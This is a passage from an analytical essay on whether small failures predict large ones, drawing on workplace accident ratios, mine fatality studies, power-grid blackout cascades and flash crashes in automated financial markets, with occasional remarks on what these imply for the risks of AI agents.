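Later ratios differ widely. In 1966 Frank Bird analysed 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies and found ten minor injuries and 600 near misses for every serious injury. Britain recorded 207 major injuries and 2,754 minor ones for every death in the mid-1990s. A 1991 study of accidents in confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for every serious injury or death.

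Some of this variation comes from definitions, but the type of work matters too. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth storey. By Heinrich's ratio, the worker would have ten chances in eleven of escaping unhurt, although a fall from that height would probably be fatal.

The American data for 2015 show similar differences under a single set of definitions. In professional and technical firms, 4,340 cases kept a worker off the job for one day and 3,860 for 31 days or more. In mines, the figures were 410 and 2,490, so the long absences outnumbered the one-day absences by about six to one.

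### A smooth curve from separate causes

Mauro, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality*, used these data to defend Heinrich. They measured severity in days lost and found a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes in each of 28 categories of work. They concluded that workplace accidents are an example of self-organized criticality, like avalanches in a sandpile. They also concluded that nearly all workplace accidents share an underlying cause, whatever their severity.

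The line doesn't cover deaths, which the data exclude. It also leaves out the 29% of cases that lasted 31 days or more, because the survey doesn't give their lengths. The line can't continue far beyond the fitted range. Its exponent of about 1 describes the density, so the tail index is about 0, and the exceedance curve of a power law with that index would never fall. If the line did continue, cases lasting from 31 days to a year should be about as common as cases lasting 3 to 30 days. The survey counted about 416,000 cases of 3 to 30 days, but only 258,000 longer ones of any length.

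A better fit would not have established a common cause either. Suppose a construction company records these accidents over ten years:

| Cause | Minor injuries | Serious injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips, cuts and strains | 970 | 70 | 0 |
| Falls from height | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| All accidents | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

In the bottom row, accidents become ten times rarer with each step up in severity, so the record looks as if a single process produced it. If the company prevents 90% of its trips, cuts and strains, minor injuries drop by 87% but the number of deaths doesn't change. The 30 minor injuries from falls are the ones worth investigating, but they make up only 3% of the minor injuries.

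Something like this may have happened across American industry. Krause, in *A New Paradigm for Fatality Prevention*, reports that nonfatal injuries fell by 51% between 1993 and 2007 while deaths fell by only 24%, so the number of deaths per nonfatal injury rose by about 55%. In construction, according to *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People* (2024), the rate of nonfatal injuries fell sharply between 2010 and 2021 while the death rate levelled off.

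These trends rule out a fixed ratio of minor injuries to deaths, but they are weaker evidence that the two have different causes. Krause warns that some companies classify injuries "creatively" to improve their figures. A sprain is easier to reclassify than a death, so part of the recorded fall in minor injuries may not be real.

### Deaths in 27,446 American mines

In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) tested more directly whether a workplace with many lesser accidents is more likely to have a death later. They used government records of 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Nearly half were sand and gravel mines, and the rest produced stone, coal, metals or other minerals. Mines had to report injuries as well as certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as roof falls, explosions and hoist failures.

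Yorio and Moore counted each mine's incidents in one year and used them to predict whether anyone would die there in the next. This happened in 668 cases, counting each year at each mine separately. Their basic model was a logistic regression,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = B₀ + B₁n,

where p is the probability of at least one death at the mine in a given year and n is the number of incidents of one type in the year before. Each additional incident multiplies the odds of a death, p/(1 − p), by e to the power B₁. This factor is called the odds ratio. When deaths are rare, the odds are almost the same as the probability.

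The study first tested each type of incident separately, then put all four into one model with the number of hours worked at the mine.

| Incident in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio, tested separately | Odds ratio, full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury with medical treatment but no lost or restricted days | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
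| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Tested separately, every type of incident predicted deaths. Because odds ratios multiply, about 25 events without injury raised the odds as much as one disabling injury. (Yorio and Moore give 83, apparently by dividing 6.63 by 0.08.)

Much of this relationship exists because mines with more workers have more accidents of every kind. In the full model, a tenfold increase in hours worked multiplied the odds of a death by about six. With hours included, ordinary injuries added almost nothing to the prediction, but disabling injuries and events without injury still improved it.

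Events that hurt nobody were more informative about later deaths than injuries that kept people off work. Mines that went on to have a death had 1.21 events without injury per 200,000 hours worked, compared with 0.18 at other mines. For injuries with lost or restricted days, the difference was only about twofold (3.62 against 1.70). About three-quarters of the events without injury were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which could easily have killed someone.

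The type of mine may explain part of this difference. A sand and gravel pit has no roof to fall, and the model did not account for whether a mine was underground or on the surface. A roof fall might therefore predict a death partly because it shows that the mine is underground.

### How the definition of severity changed the answer

If the triangle were right about prediction, more severe incidents should be better predictors of a death. The official categories did not follow that order, because injuries without lost days had a larger odds ratio than injuries with them. Yorio and Moore therefore tried another measure, the total number of lost and restricted days at the mine in the previous year. This table compares mines with those that had none:

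| Lost and restricted days in the previous year | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 2.55 | 0.95 (not significant) |
| 17–100 | 6.30 | 1.75 |
| More than 100 | 17.34 | 2.69 |

Now the odds rise steadily with severity. The official category combined one-day absences with six-month absences, and the short ones apparently diluted the effect of the long ones. Average days lost per incident gave a similar result. After allowing for hours worked, an average of ten days or fewer made no significant difference to the odds of a death, while an average of more than ten raised them by 64%.

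These steps would probably be less tidy in new data, because Yorio and Moore chose the cut-offs after trying several groupings. They conclude that a mine that reduces its lesser incidents should expect fewer deaths, though by an unknown proportion. The study is better evidence that lesser incidents predict deaths than that preventing them would prevent deaths. A badly run mine may have both more sprains and more deaths, and preventing the sprains would not necessarily make its roof safer. The study did not compare the causes of lesser incidents with those of deaths, and NIOSH's *The "safety triangle"* (2018) lists shared causes as a subject for future research.

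### What differs when an accident is serious

*The Things That Hurt People* compared the causes of 38 North American construction incidents. Thirteen had killed or seriously injured someone, 12 could have done so, and 13 had caused injuries that needed first aid at most. A panel of safety experts read each case without knowing the outcome and voted on whether each of seven factors was present.

Two factors clearly distinguished the serious injuries from the minor ones. A direct control, meaning a safeguard that works even if someone makes a mistake, was missing in all 13 serious cases but only one minor case. The work plan was absent or ignored in 12 serious cases and three minor ones. Human factors such as growing used to a risk were about as common in both groups.

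Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers defined the groups. Minor cases had to involve less than 500 joules of energy, which excluded people who fell from a roof and only bruised themselves. Potentially serious cases had to involve more than 1,500 joules, roughly the energy of an 80-kilogram person falling 1.9 metres, and had to lack a direct control, so their perfect match with the serious cases on that factor is partly automatic. These two groups were also similar on the other six factors, but with a dozen cases in each, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

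The comparison shows that low-energy accidents are a poor guide to high-energy ones. Minor and fatal accidents involving the same hazard may still have the same causes, and a Dutch study by Bellamy (2015) suggests that they often do. Every cause of the fatal accidents in that study also appeared in nonfatal ones, though in different proportions. For example, ventilation had failed in 36% of fatal explosions but only 13% of nonfatal ones. Heinrich's later wording, which limited the ratio to accidents of the same kind, is easier to defend than the famous triangle.

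### Injuries that could have been deaths

Krause, who ran a safety consultancy, concluded from work with many companies that only some minor injuries are precursors of deaths, but gave no percentage. Someone who brushes against a desk and someone who falls from a height may both end up with a small cut. Only the fall is likely to kill if it happens again, yet an injury log that records the harm done gives both the same severity.

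Michael Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, told Safety+Health that he and his colleagues also noticed in the late 1980s that the hazards killing workers there were unrelated to the sprains and strains that filled the injury reports. Senior managers resisted the idea because they believed that reducing minor injuries towards zero would eliminate deaths.

A low injury rate can also hide the risk of a disaster. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the site's low rate of personal injuries had misled BP about how safe its processes were. Injury rates are mostly based on accidents such as slips and cuts, which have little to do with whether a tower is overfull or an alarm works.

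A company looking for precursors to deaths should therefore sort events by the harm they could have done. A roof fall in an empty tunnel would then rank above a sprained wrist that keeps someone off work for two weeks. This ranking requires judgement, and a company that wants good figures may understate the possible harm. In construction, the energy involved in an event provides a rough physical check on that judgement, but people who score near misses by AI agents have no such check.

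## Power blackouts: how cascading failures produce a continuous tail or a gap

A large blackout usually starts as a small fault that spreads, whereas a sprained wrist never grows into a death. In August 2003, for example, a chain of failures cut off power to 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. When a transmission line fails, its electricity shifts at once to other lines, including some far away. If this overloads another line, that line may fail too, and the rest have to carry even more.

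In models of power grids, cascading failures can produce a continuous range of blackout sizes, but they can also leave a gap between small failures and collapse. So even if every disaster starts as a small failure that spreads, we can't assume that harm of every size will occur.

### What the blackout records show

American utilities must report a disturbance to the government if, for instance, it cuts power to more than 50,000 customers for at least an hour. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) analyses 22 years of North American reports. The tail index for the amount of power lost was 0.98 in the western grid, so a blackout ten times larger is about ten times rarer. It was 0.82 in the eastern grid, although a power law fitted the eastern data poorly. Records from other countries look similar. *Complex systems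 analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) lists density exponents that correspond to tail indices of 0.6 for Sweden and New Zealand, 0.7 for Norway and 0.8 to 0.9 for China.

The index is less certain when researchers measure blackouts by the number of customers affected. Carreras and colleagues estimated 0.82 for North American blackouts that affected more than 90,000 customers. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, used US reports from 2002 to 2018 and found 1.31 for blackouts above 140,000 customers. Clauset and colleagues had earlier found 1.3 above 230,000. A blackout 100 times larger is 44 times rarer if the index is 0.82 and about 400 times rarer if it is 1.31. The two studies with higher thresholds found higher indices, so the curve may bend downward, as it may for epidemics.

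These reports cover high-voltage transmission, but Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied the local networks of five US utilities, where storms cause many of the largest events. The tail index for the cost to customers ranged from 0.73 to 1.47. At one utility, with an index of 0.75, the worst event in 11 years cost $3,523 per customer served. A total blackout lasting a month would cost about 68 times as much. If the straight line continued that far, an event that costly would happen about once every 160 years. Ahmad and Dobson consider such extrapolation uncertain but better than assuming that the worst blackout has already happened.

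Large blackouts also account for most of the expected cost. Carreras and colleagues assume that the cost of a blackout grows as the megawatts lost raised to the power 1.5, because larger blackouts last longer. On that assumption, western blackouts above 1,000 megawatts contribute more than ten times as much expected cost as those between 100 and 1,000.

The record does not show how the curve ends, because no blackout has covered a whole North American grid. The largest western blackout, in August 1996, cut off 30,390 megawatts, about a fifth of what a total failure would cut off. Adding one hypothetical total failure to the 22 years of data raises the expected cost of large blackouts almost fivefold. Carreras and colleagues leave open whether such a failure is too rare to have happened yet or extremely unlikely ever to happen.

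Heavy tails can also occur without a cascade. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses newer records from across Europe, with separate data for Hungary and Italy, and some from the United States and Canada. It covers failures of single components, such as a generator or a transformer, rather than blackouts. The energy that these failures made unavailable had a heavy tail, with an index of 0.86 for generating units across Europe, 0.34 in Hungary and 1.01 in California. Repair time, which also has a heavy tail, partly explains this. Technicians fix most faults within hours, but major ones need special equipment and take far longer.

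### The sandpile and the grid

The best-known explanation for the tail of blackout sizes is self-organized criticality, which Mauro and colleagues applied to workplace accidents. The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced it in 1987 with a model of sand.

Their model is a table divided into squares. Grains of sand land on random squares, one at a time. When a square holds four grains it topples, and one grain moves to each of its four neighbours. Any neighbour that now holds four grains topples too, and grains that fall off the edge are lost. The next grain lands only after the toppling has stopped. The size of an avalanche is the number of topplings that one grain sets off.

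Sand accumulates while few squares are close to toppling, but once the table is overfull, almost any grain starts an avalanche that carries sand over the edge. The pile therefore settles between these two states, where on average one grain leaves for every grain that lands. Because grains can leave only at the edge, they must travel farther on a larger table, so the average avalanche is larger. Only the size of the table limits the largest avalanche. Even in this model, avalanche sizes do not follow one exact power law. In the simulations that Marković and Gros present, a tail index of about 0.15 fits the small avalanches and one of about 0.31 fits the large ones.

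Dobson and colleagues think power grids organise themselves in a similar way. Demand for electricity rises by about 2% a year, like sand landing on the table, and companies want to use their lines as fully as possible. When a blackout happens, engineers strengthen the components that caused it. When a grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare and companies profit from loading the lines more heavily, but when it has too little, frequent blackouts force them to upgrade it. In a simulation that included both the pressure to load the lines and the pressure to upgrade them, the grid moved towards a critical point, where blackout sizes followed a power law.

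If this account is right, preventing small blackouts can eventually make large ones more common. An upgrade that reduces blackouts also makes it economical to increase the load until the grid is close to its limits again. Wheatley and colleagues suspected something similar in the nuclear industry, but for power grids there is at least a model of how it could happen. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) uses a model of the same kind to test maintenance strategies that might suppress large blackouts by moving the grid away from its critical point.

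The evidence that real grids behave like this is modest. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) found that 15 years of North American blackouts resembled a record of sandpile avalanches. Both had a heavy tail of sizes and a long memory, meaning that blackouts in one period were slightly correlated with those in much earlier periods. Carreras and colleagues analysed a longer record in 2016 and found that the memory was still mild in the eastern grid, while the evidence for it in the western grid was inconclusive.

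Weron and Simonsen objected in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* that the timing of blackouts did not fit a sandpile model. About 30% happened in July and August, and long quiet periods were more common than a constant rate would produce. Carreras and colleagues replied that timing depends on what triggers blackouts, such as weather, and that a slowly changing rate of random triggers fits the data. The reply answers the objection convincingly, since a sandpile would produce the same avalanches if more grains landed in summer, but it doesn't show that real grids organise themselves. *Scale-free cascading failures* (Janicka, Sloothaak and Vlasiou, 2024) still finds too little statistical evidence that they do.

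### When a cascade dies out and when it runs away

The sandpile account explains why a grid might stay near a critical point. The branching process, a simpler model, shows what happens on either side of that point. It is the contagion model for epidemics with failures in place of infections, so each failure causes b further failures on average, independently of the others. One initial failure then leads to b failures in the next stage, b² in the one after that, and so on. If b is below 1, the average total is

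1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b).

That is 10 failures at b = 0.9 and 100 at b = 0.99. If b is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

The next table shows how often a cascade becomes large, assuming an unlimited number of components and Poisson branching. Poisson branching results when each failure has a small, independent chance of causing each of many other components to fail.

| Branching factor b | Average number of failures | Cascades with at least 100 failures | Cascades with at least 10,000 failures |
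|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | Practically none |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 1 | Infinite | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1.1 | Infinite | 19% | 18% |

At b = 1, the share of cascades with at least n failures is about 0.8/√n. This is a power law with a tail index of 0.5, so a cascade 100 times larger is only ten times rarer.

Below 1, the sizes follow nearly the same power law up to a cutoff and then fall off exponentially. Dobson and colleagues give the cutoff as

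1/(b − 1 − ln b),

which is about 190 failures at b = 0.9 and 20,000 at b = 0.99. In a grid with a few thousand lines, a branching factor of 0.99 would therefore be very hard to distinguish from 1.

Above 1, some cascades never stop by themselves. Let s be the chance that one failure starts such a runaway cascade. A failure avoids this only if none of the failures it causes directly starts one. It causes an average of bs failures that do, and the Poisson distribution gives a probability of e^(−bs) that there are none. So

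s = 1 − e^(−bs).

At b = 1.1 the solution is about 0.18, so roughly 18% of initial failures bring down the system. The other 82% cause about 11 failures on average. Fewer than 1 cascade in 50,000 passes 1,000 failures and then stops before the system collapses. In a large enough grid, the exceedance curve would therefore be almost flat between about 1,000 failures and collapse, which is the shape the gap hypothesis predicts for AI.

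This cannot be predicted from the small cascades. At b = 1.1, the cascades that die out have the same size distribution as all the cascades at b = 0.91, where runaway is impossible. An operator who had recorded only small cascades could tell the two grids apart only by waiting for a collapse. At b = 1.1 the wait would be short, because each cascade has an 18% chance of running away. But at b = 1.01 the chance is only about 2%, so a record of 30 cascades would probably contain no collapse.

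Dobson and colleagues also describe a model of 1,000 identical components with random loads, in which each failure adds a load of 0.04% of capacity to every other component. With an average load of 60% of capacity, the number of failures has a thin, roughly exponential tail. At 80%, it follows a power law over part of its range. At 90%, there is an 80% chance that all 1,000 components fail, and no cascade stops at an intermediate size. These loads correspond to branching factors of 0.5, 1 and 2. A steady increase in load can therefore change the shape of the curve abruptly.

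### One line at a time or all at once

In a real grid b changes during a cascade, because each failure leaves fewer lines to share the load. In *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models*, Sloothaak, Borst and Zwart (2018) examined a network in which the surviving lines share the load of the failed ones equally, so each failure adds slightly more load to each survivor than the one before. Even if b starts at exactly 1, their general result guarantees a power law only for cascades much smaller than the square root of the number of lines. In a network of 10,000 lines, that means cascades of well below 100 failures.

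Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, investigated why some power grid simulations had produced a power law and others two separate groups of blackouts. They simulated several networks, including a simplified version of the western US grid and an artificial grid that resembles it, and varied how much each line could carry and how overloaded lines failed.

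The simulation used two rules for line capacity. The first was the industry's standard N−1 criterion, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single line, so each line could carry just enough for the worst single failure elsewhere. The simulation then removed two lines at random. Under the second rule, each line could carry a fixed percentage more than its normal load, and the simulation removed only one line.

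They also compared two ways for overloaded lines to fail. In one, only the most overloaded line failed, and the computer recalculated the flows before the next failure. In the other, every overloaded line failed at once. The first is closer to many real blackouts, because an overloaded line takes time to heat up and sag until it touches a tree or the ground. If the current drops before then, the line may cool and survive.

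| Grid and line capacity | Overloaded lines fail one at a time | Overloaded lines fail all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Western US grid, N−1 criterion | Two groups | Two groups |
| Sparse random grid, N−1 criterion | Power law, tail index about 0.5 | Two groups |
| Western US grid, 80% spare capacity | Approximate power law | Two groups |
| Western US grid, well over 100% spare capacity | Approximate power law | Approximate power law |

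In the first row, the typical largest blackout took out about 6% of the lines when lines failed one at a time and 40% when they failed together. Having lines fail one at a time made the largest blackouts smaller, but the distribution of blackout sizes had a gap in both cases.

The N−1 criterion made cascades rare but did not eliminate the large ones. In about 97% of simulations, removing two lines overloaded no others. But in the western US model, a cascade that started had a considerable chance of taking out a significant part of the grid. A company running such a grid would have a long record of harmless faults and almost no medium-sized blackouts to learn from.

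Kornbluth and colleagues explain the results through the branching factor, b. When b is near 1, a cascade can die out at any stage. When many lines fail together, the network falls apart in a few stages, and b rises well above 1 before the cascade has had many chances to stop. Spare capacity prevents this, because moderate damage then overloads few other lines. A sparse layout can also help, because in a network already close to breaking into pieces, one failure may cut off a whole region, which reduces the load on the rest and ends the cascade. The speed of failure may matter even more for trading programs and AI agents, which can react to one another far faster than a power line heats up.

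The same rules can also give different curves in networks of different sizes. Kornbluth and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler model, in which traffic follows the shortest path between two points and points with too much traffic fail. In small, sparse networks, the sizes of the cascades followed a power law with a cutoff. As the networks grew, a gap opened between small cascades and collapse. In a larger network, more points fail after the initial damage, and the chains of failures are less likely to all die out. A curve that is continuous in a small system may therefore develop a gap as the system grows.

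These simulations also weaken the sandpile account, because neither the N−1 criterion nor one-at-a-time failure was necessary or sufficient for a power law. Kornbluth and colleagues add that an earlier simulation of a grid with growing demand and repeated upgrades produced an exponential distribution. They suspect that real grids are near the critical point because companies spend enough to keep b below 1, since a collapse would be intolerable, but only just below it, since extra capacity is expensive. If so, the continuous tail of blackout sizes results partly from what people have been willing to pay for, and a less careful industry with the same technology could have a gap in its distribution.

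### Do blackouts inherit their tail from cities?

Nesti and colleagues propose a simpler explanation that does not require a critical point. City sizes follow a power law, and a blackout that cuts off part of a city's supply affects a number of people proportional to its population, so blackout sizes would have the same tail index as city sizes.

A rough version of their model has one big city and five places so small that their own demand is negligible. Generating equal amounts at all six would cost the least, but a safety margin on the lines limits how much the city can import. With lines at 90% of their full load, the city generates 25% of its electricity and each of the other places supplies 15%. If a cascade cuts the city off from two of them, it loses 30% of its supply. That percentage depends on the details of the cascade and not on the city's size, so the same loss represents 100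 times as many people in a city of 10 million as in one of 100,000.

When the sum of heavy-tailed quantities is extremely large, it is usually because one of them is. In the model with many cities of random size, the worst blackouts are therefore those that hit an exceptionally big city, and their sizes fall along the same line as city sizes.

The sizes of American cities have a tail index of 1.37, close to the 1.31 that Nesti and colleagues found for blackouts, and each figure has a standard error of 0.08. In simulations on artificial networks, cities with power-law sizes produced blackouts with a power-law tail. When the researchers drew the city sizes from a uniform distribution instead, the heavy tail disappeared.

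Nesti and colleagues also simulated the German transmission grid. The network split only once in nearly 98% of blackouts at a moderate load and in 90% at a high load. In a branching process, by contrast, a large blackout is the sum of many small losses. The German simulation did not reproduce the power law, however. They attribute this to the size of the model, which has fewer than 600 nodes, and estimate that a grid with fixed cities needs around 10,000 to show the power-law tail.

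The match between 1.37 and 1.31 also depends on which blackout records one uses, which makes it less impressive. Carreras and colleagues found indices between 0.82 and 0.92 for the number of customers, well below the figure for cities. Nesti and colleagues argue that the data rule out critical branching, a model that implies an index of 0.5. But that index is for the number of failed components, which need not be proportional to the number of customers without power. In Kornbluth and colleagues' simulations, cascades in grids with a lot of spare capacity had indices of 1 or more even when measured in failed lines.

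*Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* (Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues, 2026) has since proved a similar result for a broad class of networks that carry electricity, road traffic or other flows. If demand has a tail index of α and the cost of a disruption grows as demand to the power δ, the cost has a tail index of α/δ. For American cities, a cost that grew with the square of their size would have an index of about 0.7. Janicka and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on which general model explains the heavy tails.

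If the city explanation is right, the curve is continuous because cities, rather than cascades, come in every size. This resembles the gradual account of AI failures in which each loss is about as large as the amount of money a system controls. Under the city explanation, a stronger grid would also make all large blackouts rarer by about the same factor without changing the tail index. Nesti and colleagues therefore suggest investing in local generation and storage to help people get through blackouts.

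Careful engineering could also produce a heavy tail. According to a theory called highly optimized tolerance, designers put most protection where they expect failures, so rare failures elsewhere can become large. Hartmann and colleagues think this may explain why some repairs take so long. Operators station crews where faults are frequent, so even a simple fault in a remote place can take a long time to fix.

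### Estimating how far failures spread

These explanations disagree about why blackout sizes have a heavy tail, but small failures can still provide information about large ones. Engineers can estimate b directly by counting how many failures follow each failure, instead of extrapolating the sizes of past blackouts. According to Carreras and colleagues, one year of line failures at a large utility is enough for this. The average blackout size is much harder to estimate. In the western grid it is about 1,500 megawatts, and even 50 years of records would leave a standard error of 280 megawatts.

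The estimate of b is precise because it uses every small cascade, including those that caused no blackout. Unlike the sizes alone, it also shows whether the grid is on the side of the critical point where cascades die out. A system that fails in cascades does not necessarily have a continuous tail, because the same process produces a gap once b exceeds 1.

But b may change as the damage spreads. In Kornbluth and colleagues' simulations, it often started near 1 and rose as the network fell apart. An engineer who measured a value below 1 in hundreds of small cascades could therefore be wrong to assume that b would still be below 1 in a cascade that had already disabled a tenth of the grid.

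## Crashes in automated financial markets

Failures can also spread through software, and financial markets provide the longest record of linked programs acting faster than people can intervene. The record includes thousands of price jumps that lasted about a second or less, and an afternoon in 2010 when the American stock market collapsed and rebounded in 36 minutes.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

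The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. That September, two US regulators published a joint account of the crash, drawing on an early version of the analysis in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010). The paper quotes their account at length.

At 2:32 p.m., when prices were already volatile, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or minutes. The 16 accounts in this group rarely held more than 4,000 contracts between them, about 5% of what the fund wanted to sell, so they soon sold again. Their trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell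 faster. Other programs bought E-minis while selling the underlying shares, which spread the fall in prices to the stock market.

By 2:45:28 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010) testified to the US Senate that in the final drop, sales of only 1,100 contracts, worth about $60 million, pushed the price down 12.75 points (about 1.2%) in half a second. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

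The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. Some individual shares did far worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most securities had returned to normal prices by 3:08.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. As prices fell, these traders managed their holdings much as they had on the previous three days, when doing so caused no visible damage. Testing each program on an ordinary day would therefore have given little warning of their combined effect when buyers were scarce.

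The market-data company Nanex disputed the official account. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports that Nanex blamed floods of quotes and delays in price data. Nanex also found that the fund's program had waited for buyers to accept its offers, and that most of its sales came after the market had hit bottom. The official figures are consistent with that timing, since the program still had 40,000 contracts to sell when trading paused. In 2015 US prosecutors also implicated the trader Navinder Sarao. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the charges included using software just before the crash for spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them.

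### Crashes that last less than a second

Much smaller crashes were common in individual shares. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) found 18,520 sudden jumps and crashes between 2006 and 2011, or roughly a dozen per trading day. In each, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds.

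The sizes of events that lasted more than a second fit a power law well, but the fit quickly broke down when the researchers included shorter events. They place the change at about 0.65 seconds for crashes and 0.95 seconds for upward jumps. They argue that markets behave differently below those limits because people can no longer respond, which leaves machines trading only with each other. Even a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to notice a checkmate.

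Their explanation is crowding. In their model, N traders choose among 2^(m+1) strategies, where m is the number of recent price movements a strategy considers. Very fast programs have to be simple, so m is small. With m = 3 there are only 16 strategies, and 1,000 programs would average more than 60 per strategy, so many would buy or sell at the same moment. With m = 12 there are 8,192 strategies, and few programs would share one. Price swings grow in proportion to N when strategies are crowded but only as the square root of N otherwise, so 100 times as many traders produce swings 100 times as large with crowding and ten times as large without it. With crowding, the model produces frequent abrupt price changes, but not changes of every size, so their sizes don't follow a power law.

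Sample size may partly explain why the power law breaks down. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000, so each reduction in the minimum duration added many events to the sample. Departures from a power law are easier to detect in larger samples, as with the Chilean phone data. Johnson and colleagues report that other statistical measures show the same transition, but comparing samples of equal size would be a fairer test.

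### One large order or many fast reactions?

Golub and colleagues blame market rules instead. They examined 5,140 of these events from four turbulent months and traced 68% of them to intermarket sweep orders. Such an order goes straight to one exchange, even if another has a better price, as long as the trader also sends orders to take the best displayed prices elsewhere. Because the rules protect only the best price at each exchange, the rest of a large order can run through worse and worse prices on one exchange while better ones remain available on others. On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and immediately returned to their earlier price. Sweep orders accounted for 57 of the 58 trades involved.

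Johnson and colleagues argued that a faulty rule was an unlikely cause because upward jumps were as common as crashes. That argument counts against a rule that affects only falling prices, but sweep orders can push prices in either direction.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, also doubt that rapid reactions between programs cause most mini flash crashes. They found 5,529 among large American companies in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of these, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%, and in more than 40%, a single order was enough to meet the 0.8% criterion. A person could have placed such an order. Shares with few standing orders were more vulnerable. Goldman Sachs, whose order book had many empty price levels, had 124 crashes in 2008, while Apple had nine. However, the data recorded times only to the nearest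 second, so they provide limited evidence about reactions within milliseconds.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, extended this work to 2014 and 2021, with 100 heavily traded shares in each year and much finer timing. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 occurred in American Airlines shares on one day in January, while many investors who had bet against certain companies were being forced to buy shares in them.

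The mechanism looked similar in all three periods. A single change in the best price often accounted for most of the movement, and in 2014 and 2021 the largest changes tended to follow small volumes of trading. The difference between the best buying and selling prices also widened before an event began. Henrichs and colleagues did not have the full order books, but they infer that traders cancel standing orders, which leaves gaps, and that the next order makes the price jump across one. Either a person or a program could place or cancel these orders. They also note that the events cluster in quiet periods around the opening and closing of the main trading session, when there is less trading to sustain chain reactions between programs.

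Algorithms handled 92% of American share trading by 2019, so the similarity between years suggests that the spread of automation did not create a new kind of event. The comparison doesn't directly test the boundary that Johnson and colleagues propose, because nearly all the events in it are too short for people to react to.

Prices did not always recover. In 2007 and 2008, about a quarter of the events had almost fully reversed after one trade, but fewer than 40% reversed completely within 100 trades, and about 30% recovered less than a fifth of the change. In every period studied, 50 to 100 trades were enough to show whether a price would recover.

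### Did the small crashes give warning of the large one?

Johnson and colleagues compare the small events to tiny cracks that can appear in an aircraft's fuselage before a piece breaks off. The ten companies whose shares had the most events were all financial institutions, which were at the centre of the 2008 crisis.

The timing makes the events look less like a warning. Golub and colleagues counted 1,058 events in September 2008, when the bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the count peaked the next month at 2,919. They studied the four months with the most events, which did not include the months just before the Flash Crash of May 2010. In any case, the events became widely known only in late 2010, after Nanex had searched for them in response to that crash.

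The small crashes did show that a share's standing orders could run out in an instant, as the E-mini's nearly did on 6 May. They revealed much less about how far a fall could spread. Most affected one share at a time, whereas the Flash Crash hit hundreds of securities. The number of events in the same second is a rough measure of spread, and the counts that Braun and colleagues published give this curve:

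| Price jumps or crashes in the same second | Number of such seconds, 2007–08 |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 4,962 |
| At least 2 | 448 |
| At least 4 | 26 |
| At least 8 | 1 |

Each doubling is rarer than the last, by factors of 11, 17 and 26. The largest cluster involved six energy companies. Extending this curve to 300 securities would have implied that such an event was practically impossible. The comparison is imperfect, because the Flash Crash unfolded over minutes and a single second determines the end of the curve. Still, the crash spread from a futures contract to the shares linked to it, and the small events gave no sign of that route.

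### Market falls that lie above the curve

Larger crashes can last for days. Johansen and Sornette, in *Large Stock Market Price Drawdowns Are Outliers*, studied drawdowns, which they define as the total fall over consecutive days of losses. They used stock indices from around the world, exchange rates, gold and 29 large American companies. About 98% of drawdowns fit an exponential curve or one with a slightly heavier tail. The largest were more common than that curve predicts, by a factor of 10 to 100 according to Li, Sornette and colleagues (2024), in *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes*. Among the indices, currencies and gold, only the French CAC 40 had no clear outliers.

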